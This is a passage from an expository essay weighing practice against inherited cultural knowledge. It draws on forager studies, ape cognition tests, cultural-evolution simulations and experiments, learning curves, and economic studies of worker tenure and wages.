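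This is good evidence that a person can find a simple technique through practice alone, but not that she can do so without any inherited knowledge. The participants had grown up with knives and broken glass, and knew that a sharp edge cuts rope. The researchers had also solved a considerable part of the problem by choosing materials that would work and putting them all within reach. Teaching helps even with this simple technology. *Teaching to make stone tools* describes an experiment in which beginners who could only watch and imitate struggled to strike successful blows, while those with a teacher did better, whether the teacher spoke or only gestured.

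Harris, Boyd and Wood interviewed 64 skilled bow makers, aged 15 to 77, among the Hadza, who hunt and gather in northern Tanzania. They asked, for example, whether an arrow would go faster, slower or no differently if the string sat further from the wood (ASU News, *Researchers take aim at the evolution of traditional technologies*, 2021). The bow makers understood some of the mechanical trade-offs but not others, and some of their design choices seemed to follow custom. Older men didn't understand more than younger ones.

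The last result counts against the idea that people learn how their tools work by using them for decades. But the interviews tested what the men could predict when asked, and as Polanyi would have pointed out, a man may know more about a bow than he can say. Harris concludes that complete understanding isn't necessary, that some features of the weapons probably do depend on it, and that the two theories are compatible. That seems right to me for the bows, though it doesn't settle how much each theory explains.

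### Children and apes

Small children should beat apes at everything if people succeed mainly because they are cleverer than other animals, but should stand out at learning from others and little else if people succeed mainly by doing that. Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, tested these predictions on 105 German children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. The children could talk but were years away from school. All the participants did the same 16 tasks, which took each of them three to five hours. The table gives the percentage of correct responses in each domain and on some of the tasks.

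| | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All physical tasks** | 68 | 68 | 59 |
| Following a hidden reward as its location changes | 57 | 70 | 47 |
| Telling from a noise where a reward is | 85 | 61 | 56 |
| Using a stick to reach a reward | 23 | 74 | 38 |
| **All social tasks** | 74 | 36 | 33 |
| Solving a problem after a demonstration | 86 | 10 | 7 |
| Understanding cues to where a reward is | 84 | 63 | 65 |
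| Gesturing to get a hidden reward | 72 | 74 | 73 |

Children and chimpanzees did equally well on the physical tasks, but children did about twice as well as chimpanzees on the social ones. Herrmann and colleagues take this as strong support for the idea that humans have special skills for learning from others, which children then use to acquire other skills. They expect that a child who grew up outside any human culture would develop few distinctively human abilities.

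The social score is the average of three scales, and one of them is based only on the demonstration task, which had three trials. Without that scale, the gap between children and chimpanzees shrinks from 38 percentage points to 20. The tie on physical tasks also depends on a single trial, the one with the stick. Children did better than chimpanzees on the other three tasks about cause and effect, by 80% to 63% on average. Herrmann and colleagues acknowledge this pattern and say that the human speciality may be understanding hidden causes in general, including other people's thoughts, which is compatible with Pinker's view.

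Leavens, Bard and Hopkins (2017), in *The mismeasure of ape social cognition*, object to the whole comparison. The children had spent their lives with people who point at things and hand them over, and they took the tests outside cages. They were also two years old, while the apes were between 3 and 21. Any of these differences could affect the scores. Leavens found that, in an earlier study of pointing, the two apes raised in human surroundings did about as well as the children. Herrmann and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection. Their apes had grown up in close contact with human carers, and an ape's boldness towards new objects and people was unrelated to its social scores. But living near human carers is very different from growing up in a family, so I think the objection stands for tasks that involve human gestures.

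The tests may also not be hard enough to reveal differences in general intelligence. *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery* and *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* later reported similar performance across species on the same or similar tests. If monkeys and ravens do about as well as chimpanzees, then a tie between chimpanzees and toddlers is weaker evidence of similar general intelligence than it first seemed.

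Even taken at face value, the scores concern the abilities used to acquire inherited knowledge. MacLean (2016) separates the question of how culture has shaped human thinking from how humans became so cultural, and Herrmann and colleagues' experiment mostly addresses the second. We can't infer from how well a toddler copies what fraction of her adult work will depend on what she copied.

### When heavy social learning evolves

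Copying saves effort, but by itself it doesn't make a population better off. Boyd and colleagues explain that copying spreads at first because the few who copy get good information without the effort of discovering it. As it spreads, copiers increasingly copy other copiers, so their information gets older and, if the environment changes, is more often wrong. Copying stops spreading when the harm from these errors cancels out the benefit of the saved effort. The average individual then does no better than before anyone copied. The population gains only if its members copy selectively or pass on improvements. Copying selectively can mean, for example, learning for themselves when that is easy or choosing successful people to imitate.

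Muthukrishna, Doebeli and colleagues (2018), in *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis*, built a simulation to find out when brains grow and social learning takes over. Each individual has a brain of size b and an amount of useful knowledge a, which can't exceed b. Learning alone yields ζ × b knowledge on average, where ζ measures how good lone learning is. Learning from someone else yields τ × that person's knowledge, where τ measures how faithfully knowledge passes between them.

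For example, with a brain of size 50, ζ = 0.5 and τ = 0.9, a lone learner ends up with 25 units of knowledge on average. Copying someone who knows 20 units yields 18, which is worse, but copying someone who knows 40 yields 36. So social learning beats learning alone only when someone else already knows enough, and in a population that starts with no knowledge, someone has to work things out first.

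Brains are also expensive. The chance of dying before reproducing is

(b² / 10,000) × e^(−λa/b)

where λ measures how much knowledge helps survival. An empty brain of size 50 carries a 25% risk of death. If λ is 1, filling it with knowledge cuts the risk to about 9%. An empty brain of size 100 is certain death.

Muthukrishna and colleagues ran their simulation for 200,000 generations with 50 groups, each starting with ten individuals who did not copy others. Under some conditions, brains first grew because larger brains made individuals better at learning alone. The knowledge these individuals produced then made copying worthwhile, better copying let knowledge accumulate, and the larger stock of knowledge supported still larger brains and groups. This requires copying to be accurate relative to what individuals can work out alone, and learners must be able to choose among people who know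 different amounts. It is less likely when a few individuals have most of the offspring, because the population then has too little variety to copy from. *Runaway brain‐culture coevolution as a reason for larger brains* (Markov and Markov, 2020) also found a runaway process, in a separate simulation where individuals occasionally invent something useful.

These simulations show that a process could work, but the outcome depends on assumptions that nobody has measured in our ancestors. They also show why it's a mistake to treat intelligence and culture as rival explanations, since individual learning starts the process and social learning later dominates it. They don't estimate what share of any actual person's performance comes from each.

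### Years of practice

Foragers' children have access to the local know-how from birth, but inherited knowledge isn't enough to make them good hunters as soon as they're strong enough. Koster and colleagues (2020), in *The Life History of Human Foraging*, estimated hunting skill from about 23,000 records of more than 1,800 hunters at 40 locations, and found that productivity peaked on average between 30 and 35. *How Long Does It Take to Become a Proficient Hunter?* (Gurven, Kaplan and Gutierrez, 2006) found that among the Tsimane of lowland Bolivia, body size was enough to explain who could hit a stationary target or notice the signs of an animal. Finding and catching important prey were harder, and could take ten to twenty years to master after a hunter reached adult size.

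Some of this delay has nothing to do with learning. Drawing a Hadza bow takes a force equal to about 70% of a man's body weight, and how much meat a hunter brings home depends on luck and effort as well as skill. Other kinds of foraging are easier, and in some places children gather more food than they need. Not all of the improvement after adulthood comes from a hunter's own practice, because hunters go out together and talk about the hunt afterwards. But Hadza boys start copying their elders' bow-making at about three, so a curve that begins in the late teens leaves out fifteen years of practice and could easily understate what practice contributes.

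When Hewlett and Cavalli-Sforza (1986) asked Aka foragers in central Africa how they had learned a list of skills, the foragers credited their parents with about 80% of them. That figure is a share of skills, so it doesn't show how much of the foragers' performance came from inherited knowledge. A man whose father showed him how to track will name his father, however many years he then spent tracking. Boyd and colleagues describe childhood in such societies as involving both learning from adults and practice. Adults seldom explain why they do things and tend to discourage questions. Children rehearse with toy versions of adult tools and experiment little beyond what they need to master adults' existing skills.

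### What carries over to a modern job

Without any inherited knowledge, the customer support agent couldn't do her job at all. The same is true of almost any job, so the removal share of inherited knowledge doesn't distinguish one job from another. We can also infer almost nothing from it about the removal share of practice. Cooking manioc and tracking game both depend on inherited knowledge, but a careful beginner can learn the first within days and may need many years to learn the second.

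The explorers' situation also has no close parallel in an office, where an agent can ask a colleague or look things up. A comparable test would move an experienced agent to a firm whose product she had never seen, with no manual and nobody to ask. She would still solve some problems, and we could measure how much she needed the new firm's know-how by the drop in her output. We can't estimate this from Franklin's men, because the knowledge they lacked was about surviving in the Arctic and we can observe only that they died.

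A forecaster usually wants to know how much practice adds for someone who already has the inherited knowledge, and the hunting records come closer to showing this than the expeditions do. But an agent may not need until her thirties to become good, because she gets feedback more often than a hunter. If her chats take 40 minutes, she can find out about ten times a day whether her diagnosis was right, while a hunter may go days without seeing an animal worth shooting.

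## Comparing lone learners with chains of learners in experiments

Franklin's men differed from the Inuit in health, numbers and equipment as well as knowledge. An experimenter can make a fairer comparison by giving everyone the same unfamiliar task and letting only some learn from others.

### Rogers's paradox

The idea that copying spreads until it no longer helps comes from Rogers's (1988) mathematical model in *Does biology constrain culture*. *Model 18*, an online tutorial on simulating cultural evolution, uses numbers simple enough to follow by hand.

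In each generation, everyone needs to find the correct behaviour for the current environment, such as which mushrooms to eat. Everyone gets a payoff of 1, plus another 1 if their behaviour is correct. Lone learners find the correct behaviour half the time and lose 0.2 of their payoff for the effort. Copiers lose nothing and do whatever a random member of the previous generation did. The environment has a 10% chance of changing between generations, which makes everything the previous generation knew wrong. Individuals with higher payoffs have more offspring, who learn the same way as their parents.

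A lone learner averages 1 + 0.5 − 0.2 = 1.3, whatever the others do. A copier's average depends on how many others copy.

- If copiers are very rare, half of the previous generation was right. A copier is then right 0.9 × 0.5 = 45% of the time and averages 1.45, so copying spreads.
- If everyone copies, nobody looks at the environment. After the first change everyone is wrong and stays wrong, and the average falls to 1.
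- In between, copiers also average 1.3 if they are right 30% of the time. For that, a third of the previous generation must have been right, since 0.9 × 1/3 = 0.3. This happens when five sixths of the population copies: 5/6 × 0.3 + 1/6 × 0.5 = 1/3.

The population therefore settles at about 83% copiers (in the tutorial's simulation, the share fluctuates around 80%). Everyone then averages 1.3, the same as if nobody copied, a result known as Rogers's paradox.

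The removal share of copying in this population is zero, although five out of six members copied their behaviour. If lone learning disappeared instead, the population would lose everything above the baseline of 1. How often people copy is therefore a poor guide to how much copying contributes. This is another reason to be careful with figures like the 80% of skills that Aka foragers credited to their parents.

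The paradox depends on everyone being either a copier or a lone learner for life. Enquist, Eriksson and Ghirlanda (2007), in *Critical social learning*, let individuals copy first and experiment only if the copied behaviour turns out badly. Suppose that everyone does this, and that a fraction r of them end up right. Copying works for 0.9r of them, and half of the rest succeed by experimenting:

r = 0.9r + 0.5 × (1 − 0.9r) = 0.5 + 0.45r

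This gives r = 0.5/0.55, or about 91%. Only about 18% have to experiment in an average generation, which lowers the average payoff by about 0.04, to 1 + 0.91 − 0.04 = 1.87. With culture, the population now does much better than the 1.3 it would get from lone learning. *Rogers' paradox recast and resolved* also considers individuals who experiment first and copy only if that fails. With the tutorial's numbers, they are right just as often but lose 0.2 every time by experimenting, so they average 1.71.

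Enquist and colleagues found that copying first is stable against the strategies of only copying and only learning on one's own, unless copying is very inaccurate, the environment changes a great deal or copying takes much more effort than learning on one's own. Copying first also requires the learner to notice when a copied behaviour has failed, which is easier when a customer gets angry than when manioc has been badly prepared.

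### The tournament

Real learners face more options than right and wrong. Rendell and colleagues (2010), in *Why Copy Others?*, offered a prize of €10,000 for the best program for learning in a simulated world with 100 possible behaviours. A few of the behaviours paid very well, most paid little, and the payoffs changed from time to time. In each round, an agent made one of three moves:

- **Innovate** told it the payoff of a random behaviour it didn't yet know.
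- **Observe** told it, with some error, what another agent was doing and how well that paid.
- **Exploit** used a behaviour it already knew, and was the only move that earned anything.

Every move took one round, so copying took as long as trial and error. Agents lived for 50 rounds on average, and those with higher average earnings were more likely to reproduce.

The organisers ran the 104 entries against each other in pairs, then put the best ten into a single population. The winner, a program called *discountmachine*, learned almost entirely by observing and gave less weight to older information. When the organisers altered it so that it could only innovate, it came last among the finalists.

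This surprised the organisers, partly because 53% of the Observe moves in the first stage taught the agent nothing new. Copying was still worthwhile because agents usually performed the best behaviour they knew, so observers saw behaviours that had already been selected. Under the tournament's distribution of payoffs, if the average behaviour has a payoff of 1, the better of two random behaviours has an average payoff of 1.5, and the best of five about 2.3. An agent who innovated got only an average behaviour. The support agents' AI assistant also benefits from this kind of selection, because it draws on top performers' chats.

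Something like Rogers's result still held for whole populations. When Rendell and colleagues filled a population with copies of a single finalist, the programs that had done best in the tournament tended to earn the least. Heavy copiers did well as long as other programs innovated, but without those programs they depended on mistakes in copying to discover anything new.

People seem to copy less than these programs did. *Higher frequency of social learning in China than in the West* reports that several research groups found people copying less than was best for them. In a 100-question online quiz in *The emergence and adaptive use of prestige*, 68 of the 225 participants never copied an answer, and only 19 copied on more than half of the questions. In the versions of the quiz that showed participants' success or prestige, those who copied more tended to score higher. Workers may therefore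 be able to learn more from their colleagues than they do now.

### Intelligent agents that seldom innovate

In the tournament, the payoff of each behaviour didn't depend on the others. Miu and Morgan (2020), in *Cultural adaptation is maximised when intelligent individuals rarely think for themselves*, simulated tasks in which the parts of a solution affect each other, as the steps of a recipe do. An agent had to choose one of ten options for each of ten steps, and an option's payoff depended on the choices at the two steps before it. On hard tasks, a mismatch between these choices removed almost all of the payoff. The most intelligent agents considered how a choice would affect the next two steps, while the least intelligent didn't look ahead.

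The first generation worked alone. Later generations inherited solutions in one of three ways. Some took one agent's solution and tried to improve it. Others combined steps from several agents, favouring agents with high total payoffs, without trying to understand why a step worked. The rest combined steps and then tried to improve the result.

Intelligence mattered most on hard tasks. When agents both combined what they had inherited and improved it, the most intelligent did 10% better than the least intelligent on easy tasks and 55% better on hard ones. But on hard tasks, intelligent agents did 12% better when they only combined what they had inherited than when they also improved it. Improving a step helped in the short run but made everyone's solutions similar, often before the population had found a good one. So in the best populations, the first generation supplied good material and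 later generations only combined it.

The title somewhat overstates the finding. Miu and Morgan compared populations where everyone tried to improve on what they inherited with populations where nobody did after the first generation, and they expect a mixture would do best. Culture also typically gave only about a 10% gain over an intelligent agent working alone, because such an agent could already find a good solution. The simulation provides stronger evidence that solutions can improve without understanding than that people should stop thinking.

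### Passing on what you know

Experiments with people often use a transmission chain, in which one person attempts a task and passes on something such as a finished object, instructions or a demonstration. The next person attempts the task with that help, then passes on her own version. Researchers run many chains because a single chain might improve just because one talented person joined it. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study of cultural evolution* (Derex, Edmiston and colleagues, 2024) lists paper aeroplanes, hand-axes and baskets among the things that chains have improved. In a 2019 experiment by Derex, Bonnefon, Boyd and Mesoudi, participants improved a wheel without matching gains in understanding, much as Hadza bow makers can make good bows without fully understanding them.

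In *Learning to solve complex tasks by growing knowledge culturally across generations*, Tessler, Madeano and colleagues (2021) recruited 80 people online and arranged them in ten chains of eight. Everyone played the same ten simple video games, each with four to six levels. The instructions covered little except which keys to press, and players had only two lives per game. Before each game, a player read a message from the previous player in the chain. Afterwards she could edit the message before it went to the next player, and part of her pay depended on how well that player did.

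The first players completed almost 20 levels across the ten games, and each later generation completed about 1.5 more than the one before. Later players also needed fewer key presses per level. The typical message grew from two sentences to six, and players who did well edited it more. When a weak player failed early in a game, the message often survived, and the next player could sometimes finish the whole game.

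At 1.5 extra levels per generation, the eighth player would complete about 30 levels. Without a message, she would presumably do about as well as a first player, so removing the messages would reduce the number of levels she completes by roughly a third. That third reflects only knowledge of these particular games, because every player could already read and use a keyboard. The equivalent loss from removing practice is unknown, because every player had the same two lives.

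Tessler and colleagues compared the chains with people who had played the games alone in an earlier study, with unlimited lives. In most games, the average chain and the average lone player reached the same highest level after about the same number of lives. The games that chains mastered slowly also took lone players longer. By the eighth generation, a few sentences helped a player about as much as playing the 14 lives that earlier players in the chain had used.

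That comparison is weaker than the one between generations because nobody randomly assigned players to chains or to playing alone. The lone players came from a different website and had lower base pay. They restarted from the last level they had reached, while each new member of a chain began at the first level. The lone players' unlimited lives may also have made them more willing to take risks. Counting lives also leaves out the time people spent reading and writing messages, which learning from others required.

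### When practising alone wins

In a 2024 experiment, Derex and colleagues assigned people at random and measured time in minutes. The 570 participants, all students at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, played a computer game about making totem poles. They started with six basic resources and could combine up to four items at a time in a virtual workshop. Most combinations produced nothing, but some produced tools that could be used in further combinations. A player needed at least eight discoveries before she could cut a log and build even the simplest totem pole. More complex logs were worth more. Her score was the value of her best totem pole plus 15 points for every new item.

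Students played in one of four conditions:

- 59 played alone for four sessions of 25 minutes on separate days, though six of them dropped out.
- 41 played alone for a single session of 50 minutes.
- 212 formed 53 chains of four, and each played for 25 minutes.
- 258 played for 25 minutes in groups of two or four, whose members could look at each other's discoveries.

The game recorded how to make each item a player had discovered. At the start of a new session, a returning lone player received her own record, while a new member of a chain received the previous member's. Neither received the items, so both had to make them again.

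After the first 25 minutes, lone players and the first members of chains scored similarly. After 50 minutes, lone players, now in their second session, led groups of two by about 124 points (95% interval 36 to 216). After 100 minutes, lone players led chains by about 285 points (147 to 423). Chains and groups of four didn't differ reliably.

Much of this advantage came from spending less time remaking known items. In the last session, lone players needed an average of 3.2 minutes to remake what was in their record, while the last members of chains needed 8.7 minutes, although they had fewer items to make. That left lone players 87% of the session to look for something new, and chain members only 65%. Lone players also had a chance to remember which combinations had failed, which the record didn't show. People in groups also wasted effort by trying the same combinations as each other. In groups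 of four, only 34% of an average player's combinations were new to the group, compared with 45% in groups of two.

Fatigue probably explains why a single long session was less useful. People who played for 50 minutes without a break tried an average of 210 combinations in the first half and 176 in the second. Those who came back on another day tried about as many as before and scored higher than people who had played straight through, even though they had to remake everything first. They could also think about the game between sessions, and they received extra course credit for completing all four.

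This experiment is useful for separating practice from inherited knowledge because the game wrote everyone's successful recipes down perfectly. Later members of chains had complete instructions for everything in their record and were still slow to carry them out. The 285 points aren't a pure measure of that slowness, since a faster player also discovers more and so begins the next session with a better record. But they show that even exact written knowledge didn't replace practice in this game. (Copies of a single AI system might avoid some of this loss if they could share what practice had taught one of them.)

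### What to compare a chain with

One could also read the same experiment as evidence that culture helps. Scores rose from one generation to the next, so someone who inherited a good record did better in her 25 minutes than someone who started with nothing. Whether culture appears to help depends on how much time the lone player gets.

| What the comparison keeps equal | Lone player's time | Who scores higher |
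|---|---|---|
| Time per person | 25 minutes | The last member of a chain |
| Total time, on separate days | Four sessions of 25 minutes | The lone player |
| Total time, in one sitting | 50 minutes | Neither, compared with two chain members or a group of two |

Critics of earlier experiments had argued that a lone player should get as much time as a whole chain, because otherwise the chain might succeed only through having more time. If four people spend 25 minutes each, the lone player should get 100. Derex and colleagues reply that this comparison isn't neutral either, because it gives one person four times as much practice as anyone in the chain and may also exhaust her. They add that the usual claim about culture is that its products exceed what one person could achieve in a lifetime, which no laboratory experiment can test.

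The right way to compare a lone learner with a chain depends on the question. A manager who can pay for 100 minutes of work should compare them at equal total time, including time spent rereading records and repeating each other's attempts, because she pays for that too. Based on these results, she should give the whole job to one person and spread it over several days. Someone asking how much a worker owes to inherited knowledge should compare them at equal time per person, because a worker has only her own time and inherits what others spent theirs discovering.

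What people pass on also matters. Derex and colleagues expect that handing over the finished tools as well as the recipes would have narrowed the gap between chains and lone players. Handing over finished tools is closer to what happens in many jobs. A new support agent gets working chat software on her first day and doesn't have to build it from instructions. But she has to learn to diagnose faults herself, and in that respect she is more like the last member of a chain, working from a recipe.

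### From an hour to a career

Nobody practiced the totem game for more than 100 minutes, about the length of two and a half of the support agent's chats. Tessler and colleagues' players typically finished all ten games, including the messages, in about an hour. People can keep improving at a job for years, so these experiments can't show how much practice eventually adds. Participants also received very little inherited knowledge, only a page of recipes or a few sentences, and they already had many years of schooling. Because the experiments include so little of either source, there is no reason to expect the ratio of practice to inherited knowledge to match the ratio in a job.

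Feedback in the totem game is also unusually good. A failed combination wastes one click, and the player sees immediately that it failed. At work, a wrong guess can lose a customer, and the agent may never hear about it. Practice should therefore be less productive at work than in the game, and advice more valuable. But the game recorded every recipe correctly, whereas a skilled colleague may be unable to describe what she does.

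Online programming contests are closer to real work. Miu, Gulley and colleagues (2018), in *Innovation and cumulative culture through tweaks and leaps in online programming contests*, studied contests in which participants could see and reuse each other's code. Only 3.8% of the entries consisted of at least 50% new lines, and half of all entries were nearly identical to the leading entry at the time. But counting copied lines doesn't measure how much copying helped the contestants, for the same reason that counting copiers doesn't in Rogers's model. A single new line may make an entry win, and recognising which line to change probably takes practice.

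Inherited knowledge becomes harder to do without as a task grows. In the totem game, members of chains spent about 20% of the session remaking inherited items after one generation and 35% after three. If that continued, later members would have no time left to discover anything. People in real occupations face the same problem, and partly avoid it by specialising and by using tools they needn't understand. A lone player could beat a chain of four because she could spend as much time on the game as all four together, but nobody could do the same for payroll software, which depends on far more than one lifetime of work.

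## Measuring what workers gain from experience

Some employers record how much each worker produces, so economists can follow workers for much longer than a laboratory experiment lasts, often from their first day until they stop improving. In the jobs studied this way, most of the gain comes within the first year, and its size varies widely.

### The learning curve

T. P. Wright's 1936 formula for airframes has the general form

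cost = a × n^(−b)

where a is the cost of the first unit, n is the number of units made so far, and b determines how quickly the cost falls. Engineers usually describe such a curve by what happens when n doubles. On an 80% curve, each doubling cuts the cost by a fifth. To find b, we set 2^(−b) = 0.8, which gives b = −ln(0.8)/ln(2), or about 0.32. Wright's exponent of one third gives 2^(−1/3) = 0.79, so his airframes followed very nearly an 80% curve.

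| Units made | Hours for the latest unit |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100 |
| 2 | 80 |
| 4 | 64 |
| 8 | 51 |
| 16 | 41 |
| 1,000 | 11 |

The first doubling takes one extra unit, but the doubling from 500 to 1,000 takes 500. A worker on this curve who produces the same number of units each year therefore improves as much in her second year as in her third and fourth years together.

The gap between a new worker and an experienced one depends heavily on how long we count a worker as new. Suppose the customer support agent answers 2,000 chats in her first year and follows an 80% curve. By the end of the year, she is almost 12 times as fast as in her first chat, but only about 3.3 times as fast as at the end of her first week, after 50 chats.

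Kenneth Arrow's *The Economic Implications of Learning by Doing* (1962) turned Wright's observation about aeroplanes into a theory of economic growth. Arrow measured experience by an economy's cumulative investment. In his model, each new machine embodies what people have learned by the time they build it, and it doesn't improve after that. Output per worker rises because newer machines are better, even if no worker becomes more skilled. This is a reason not to use an exponent estimated from an industry's costs to describe how one person learns.

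Psychologists disagree about whether individuals follow this kind of curve at all. Newell and Rosenbloom (1981), in *Mechanisms of Skill Acquisition and the Law of Practice*, found power curves like Wright's in tasks as different as reading inverted text and rolling cigars. The main rival is an exponential curve:

time = c + d × e^(−kn)

Here c is the fastest time the learner will ever reach, d is how far above it she starts, and k determines how fast she learns. On an exponential curve, each attempt removes the same fraction of the remaining gap between her time and c, while on a power curve that fraction shrinks as she gains experience.

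*The Power Law Repealed* (Heathcote, Brown and Mewhort, 2000) reanalysed data on 475 people from 24 experiments and found that exponential curves usually fitted individual learners better than power curves. It argued that the power curve was partly a product of averaging. For example, two workers might start equally far from their best possible performance, with one halving her gap every week and the other every eight weeks. Their average gap falls by 29% in the first week but by only 9% in the ninth, because the fast learner has almost nothing left to gain by then. The average makes learning appear to slow, although neither worker's rate has changed.

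If individuals follow exponential curves, a worker soon gets close to her limit and gains almost nothing from further practice. A power curve fitted to a group's first months could then predict years of improvement that no member of the group will make.

### Jobs where somebody counts the output

Windshield installers mostly work individually, so their employer can tell how much each of them produces. *Tenure and output* (Shaw and Lazear, 2008) reports that workers' output at one installation company rose steeply over their first eight months and was 53% higher after a year than at the start. De Grip's review for IZA World of Labor describes a study of call-centre agents whose performance rose 64% within their first year.

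Factory workers may stop improving sooner. The economist Andrew Weiss found that newly hired production workers improved greatly in their first few months, but not noticeably after six months. He concluded that the workers' own learning couldn't explain the large productivity gains that accompany growth in a factory's cumulative output.

New York taxi drivers gained much less than the installers. *Learning by Driving* (Haggag, McManus and Paci, 2017) used records of all 171 million yellow-cab rides in 2009 to follow 1,771 new drivers. Taxi driving is well suited to measuring what workers learn from experience because drivers have essentially the same equipment, charge the same prices and decide for themselves where to look for passengers. The average driver's hourly fares rose by 7% between his first shift and his hundredth. That is about 1% for each doubling of experience, or a 99% curve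 in Wright's terms.

The gain from experience is larger than average in difficult situations. Passengers choose where a ride ends, so even new drivers sometimes end up in neighbourhoods where the next fare is hard to find. In the hardest neighbourhoods, drivers on their first shift earned 14% less than experienced drivers in the same situation, while in the easiest ones the two groups earned essentially the same. New drivers improved fastest in the hard neighbourhoods and soon caught up. Experience in a particular neighbourhood helped them there more reliably than experience in the rest of the city.

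The overall gain is probably small in part because the 7% measures only what drivers gained after getting a licence, when they already knew how to do most of the job. They could drive before they applied, and to get the licence they had to attend taxi school for 24 or 80 hours and pass a geography test.

Ride-hailing drivers also improve with experience. In *The Gender Earnings Gap in the Gig Economy*, Cook, Diamond and colleagues found that men driving for Uber in the United States earned 7% more per hour than women, and that men's greater experience explained a third of this gap, or about 2 percentage points.

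### Workers who quit, and better shifts

Tenure studies can mismeasure learning when workers leave. Suppose that half of a firm's agents solve 20 problems a week, the other half solve 40, and nobody ever improves. If the slower agents quit within a year, average output rises from 30 to 40, and experience appears to have raised it by a third. If the best agents leave for better jobs instead, average output can stay flat even when the remaining agents are improving.

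Haggag and colleagues deal with this by comparing each driver with himself at different dates, which removes fixed differences in ability. But the result still describes only drivers who stayed, because their sample of new drivers leaves out anyone who worked fewer than 50 shifts, such as a man who learned slowly and quit after a month.

Experienced workers may also get easier or more profitable work. Taxi fleets tend to assign shifts by seniority, which gives experienced drivers the more lucrative hours. Without controls for this and other differences, the estimated effect of experience was three times as large as with them. In their *Online Appendix to Learning by Driving*, Haggag, McManus and Paci repeat the analysis for drivers who worked in every month after they started. Adding the controls reduces these drivers' estimated gain over 100 shifts from about 26% to about 9%. A steep tenure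 curve from a less detailed dataset might therefore be flatter with similar controls.

### Experienced and new workers in different jobs

Most jobs don't produce anything as easy to count as windshields. *How Worker Productivity and Wages Grow with Tenure and Experience* (Caplin, Lee and colleagues, 2022) instead uses a survey of managers at 2,747 Danish firms about each firm's most common occupation. Managers imagined a new employee aged 35 or older with no relevant experience, and estimated how long she would need before more time at the firm stopped making a substantial difference.

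About half of the managers said one year was enough, 27% said three or four years, and 10% said at least five. The average was 2.9 years in occupations that require a high level of knowledge, 1.8 in office work and customer service, and 1.5 in unskilled manual work. Jobs within the same broad occupation also differed a lot.

Caplin and colleagues then used a model of pay to estimate how fast a worker's productivity grows until it levels off. Multiplying the annual growth rate by the average number of years until then gives the logarithm of the ratio between an experienced worker's output and a new worker's. In jobs that take at least five years to learn, for example, 0.076 × 5.9 = 0.45, so the estimated ratio is e^0.45, or about 1.57. The table shows these ratios alongside those from the studies of measured output.

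| Job | Experienced worker's output, if a new worker's is 1 | Period |
|---|---|---|
| New York taxi driver | 1.07 | First 100 shifts |
| Danish jobs that take one year to learn | 1.13 | 1 year |
| Danish jobs that take two years | 1.25 | 2 years |
| Danish jobs that take three or four years | 1.38 | 3.2 years on average |
| Windshield installer | 1.53 | First year |
| Danish jobs that take at least five years | 1.57 | 5.9 years on average |
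| Call-centre agent | 1.64 | First year |

The Danish ratios are based on managers' impressions and on assumptions about pay, and they are probably too low. The model includes an assumption about how much higher pay is, relative to output, for a new worker than for an experienced one. Caplin and colleagues chose the smallest figure that fitted the survey, 7%, and a larger one would imply faster productivity growth. Differences in what each study counted as output may also help explain the gap between Danish customer service and the call centre.

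All of these ratios are well below the one in the invented example, where practice tripled the number of problems an agent solved. Higher ratios may well exist, because a firm's most common job is rarely its most specialised, and the studies of measured output cover work that is simple enough to count. A surgeon's tenth year could matter more than a windshield installer's, but data on windshield installers can't show whether it does.

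Danish managers also said that in jobs that take a beginner at least five years to learn, three or four years of relevant experience at other firms would cut the time needed from 5.9 years to 2.7. In jobs that take a beginner one year, they said even someone with ten years of relevant experience would need about six months. Presumably much of what she has to learn is specific to the firm, such as its software or customers, and she can learn a lot of it by asking.

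### Wages as a substitute for output

Economists who have no record of output often work from wages, using Mincer's earnings function:

ln(wage) = β₀ + β₁ × schooling + β₂ × experience + β₃ × experience²

with schooling and experience in years. β₁ is roughly the proportional gain from another year of school. β₃ is usually negative, so that wages rise more slowly as experience accumulates. With invented values of 0.04 for β₂ and −0.0007 for β₃, the first year of work raises the wage by about 4% and the twentieth by a little over 1%. After twenty years the logarithm has risen by 0.8 − 0.28 = 0.52, which means a wage about 68% higher. Many datasets don't record experience, so researchers often use age minus years of schooling minus six, which counts years of unemployment or childcare as experience.

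Estimates of the return to experience vary widely. Caplin and colleagues cite one study that puts it at about 2% a year, plus less than 1% for each year with the same employer. Another study they cite finds 6–10% a year early in a career, plus 2–4% for time with the employer. Their own average estimates for the period before a worker levels off are 3.5–4.3% a year for experience and 1.1–4.8% for time with the employer.

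Even an exact estimate of wage growth would be an imperfect measure of skill. A support agent can get a 10% raise by moving to a better-paying firm, or by showing her manager that firm's offer, without getting any better at her job. Gregory (2020), in *Firms as Learning Environments*, built a model of German workers' careers to separate such raises from growth in skill. She compared younger and older workers in the same firm, assuming that the older ones were no longer learning much and that their raises therefore mostly reflected competition between employers. In her model, skill accounts for about two thirds of the rise in average earnings over a career. That share depends on the assumption about older workers and includes skill learned from colleagues.

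Pay can also rise with seniority by design. The economist Edward Lazear proposed that some firms underpay people at first and overpay them later, which gives workers a reason not to shirk or leave. Wage growth would then overstate the growth in skill. In the Danish data wage growth understates it, since Caplin and colleagues estimate that each year with an employer raises productivity two to three times as much as it raises the wage. New workers are paid more than they produce, and the firm gets its money back once they have learned the job.

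Belley (2017), in *Understanding Wage Growth*, tested whether people become more skilled just by working. If they do, two women of the same age, ability and current wage who work the same number of hours should get the same raise, even if only one plans to have children soon. Using an American survey that followed people over many years, he found that the wages of future mothers grew 2 to 3 percentage points a year more slowly than those of other women who worked the same hours. He takes this as evidence that something besides hours on the job drives wage growth. That could be effort spent on learning new skills or looking for a better job, or it could be the way employers treat women they expect to leave, which his test can't rule out. In any of these cases, a year of experience doesn't correspond to a fixed amount of practice.

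### The dispute over deliberate practice

Psychologists have argued for decades about how far practice explains differences in performance. Ericsson, Krampe and Tesch-Römer (1993), in *The Role of Deliberate Practice in the Acquisition of Expert Performance*, asked violin students at a Berlin music academy how much they had practised alone at each age. By 18, the best students had practised for about 7,400 hours on average, good students for about 5,300, and students training to be music teachers for about 3,400. Ericsson and colleagues argued that much of what people usually attribute to talent comes from deliberate practice, which they defined as exercises designed, usually by a teacher, to improve a particular aspect of performance through feedback and repetition. They excluded ordinary work because people at work mostly do what they can already do.

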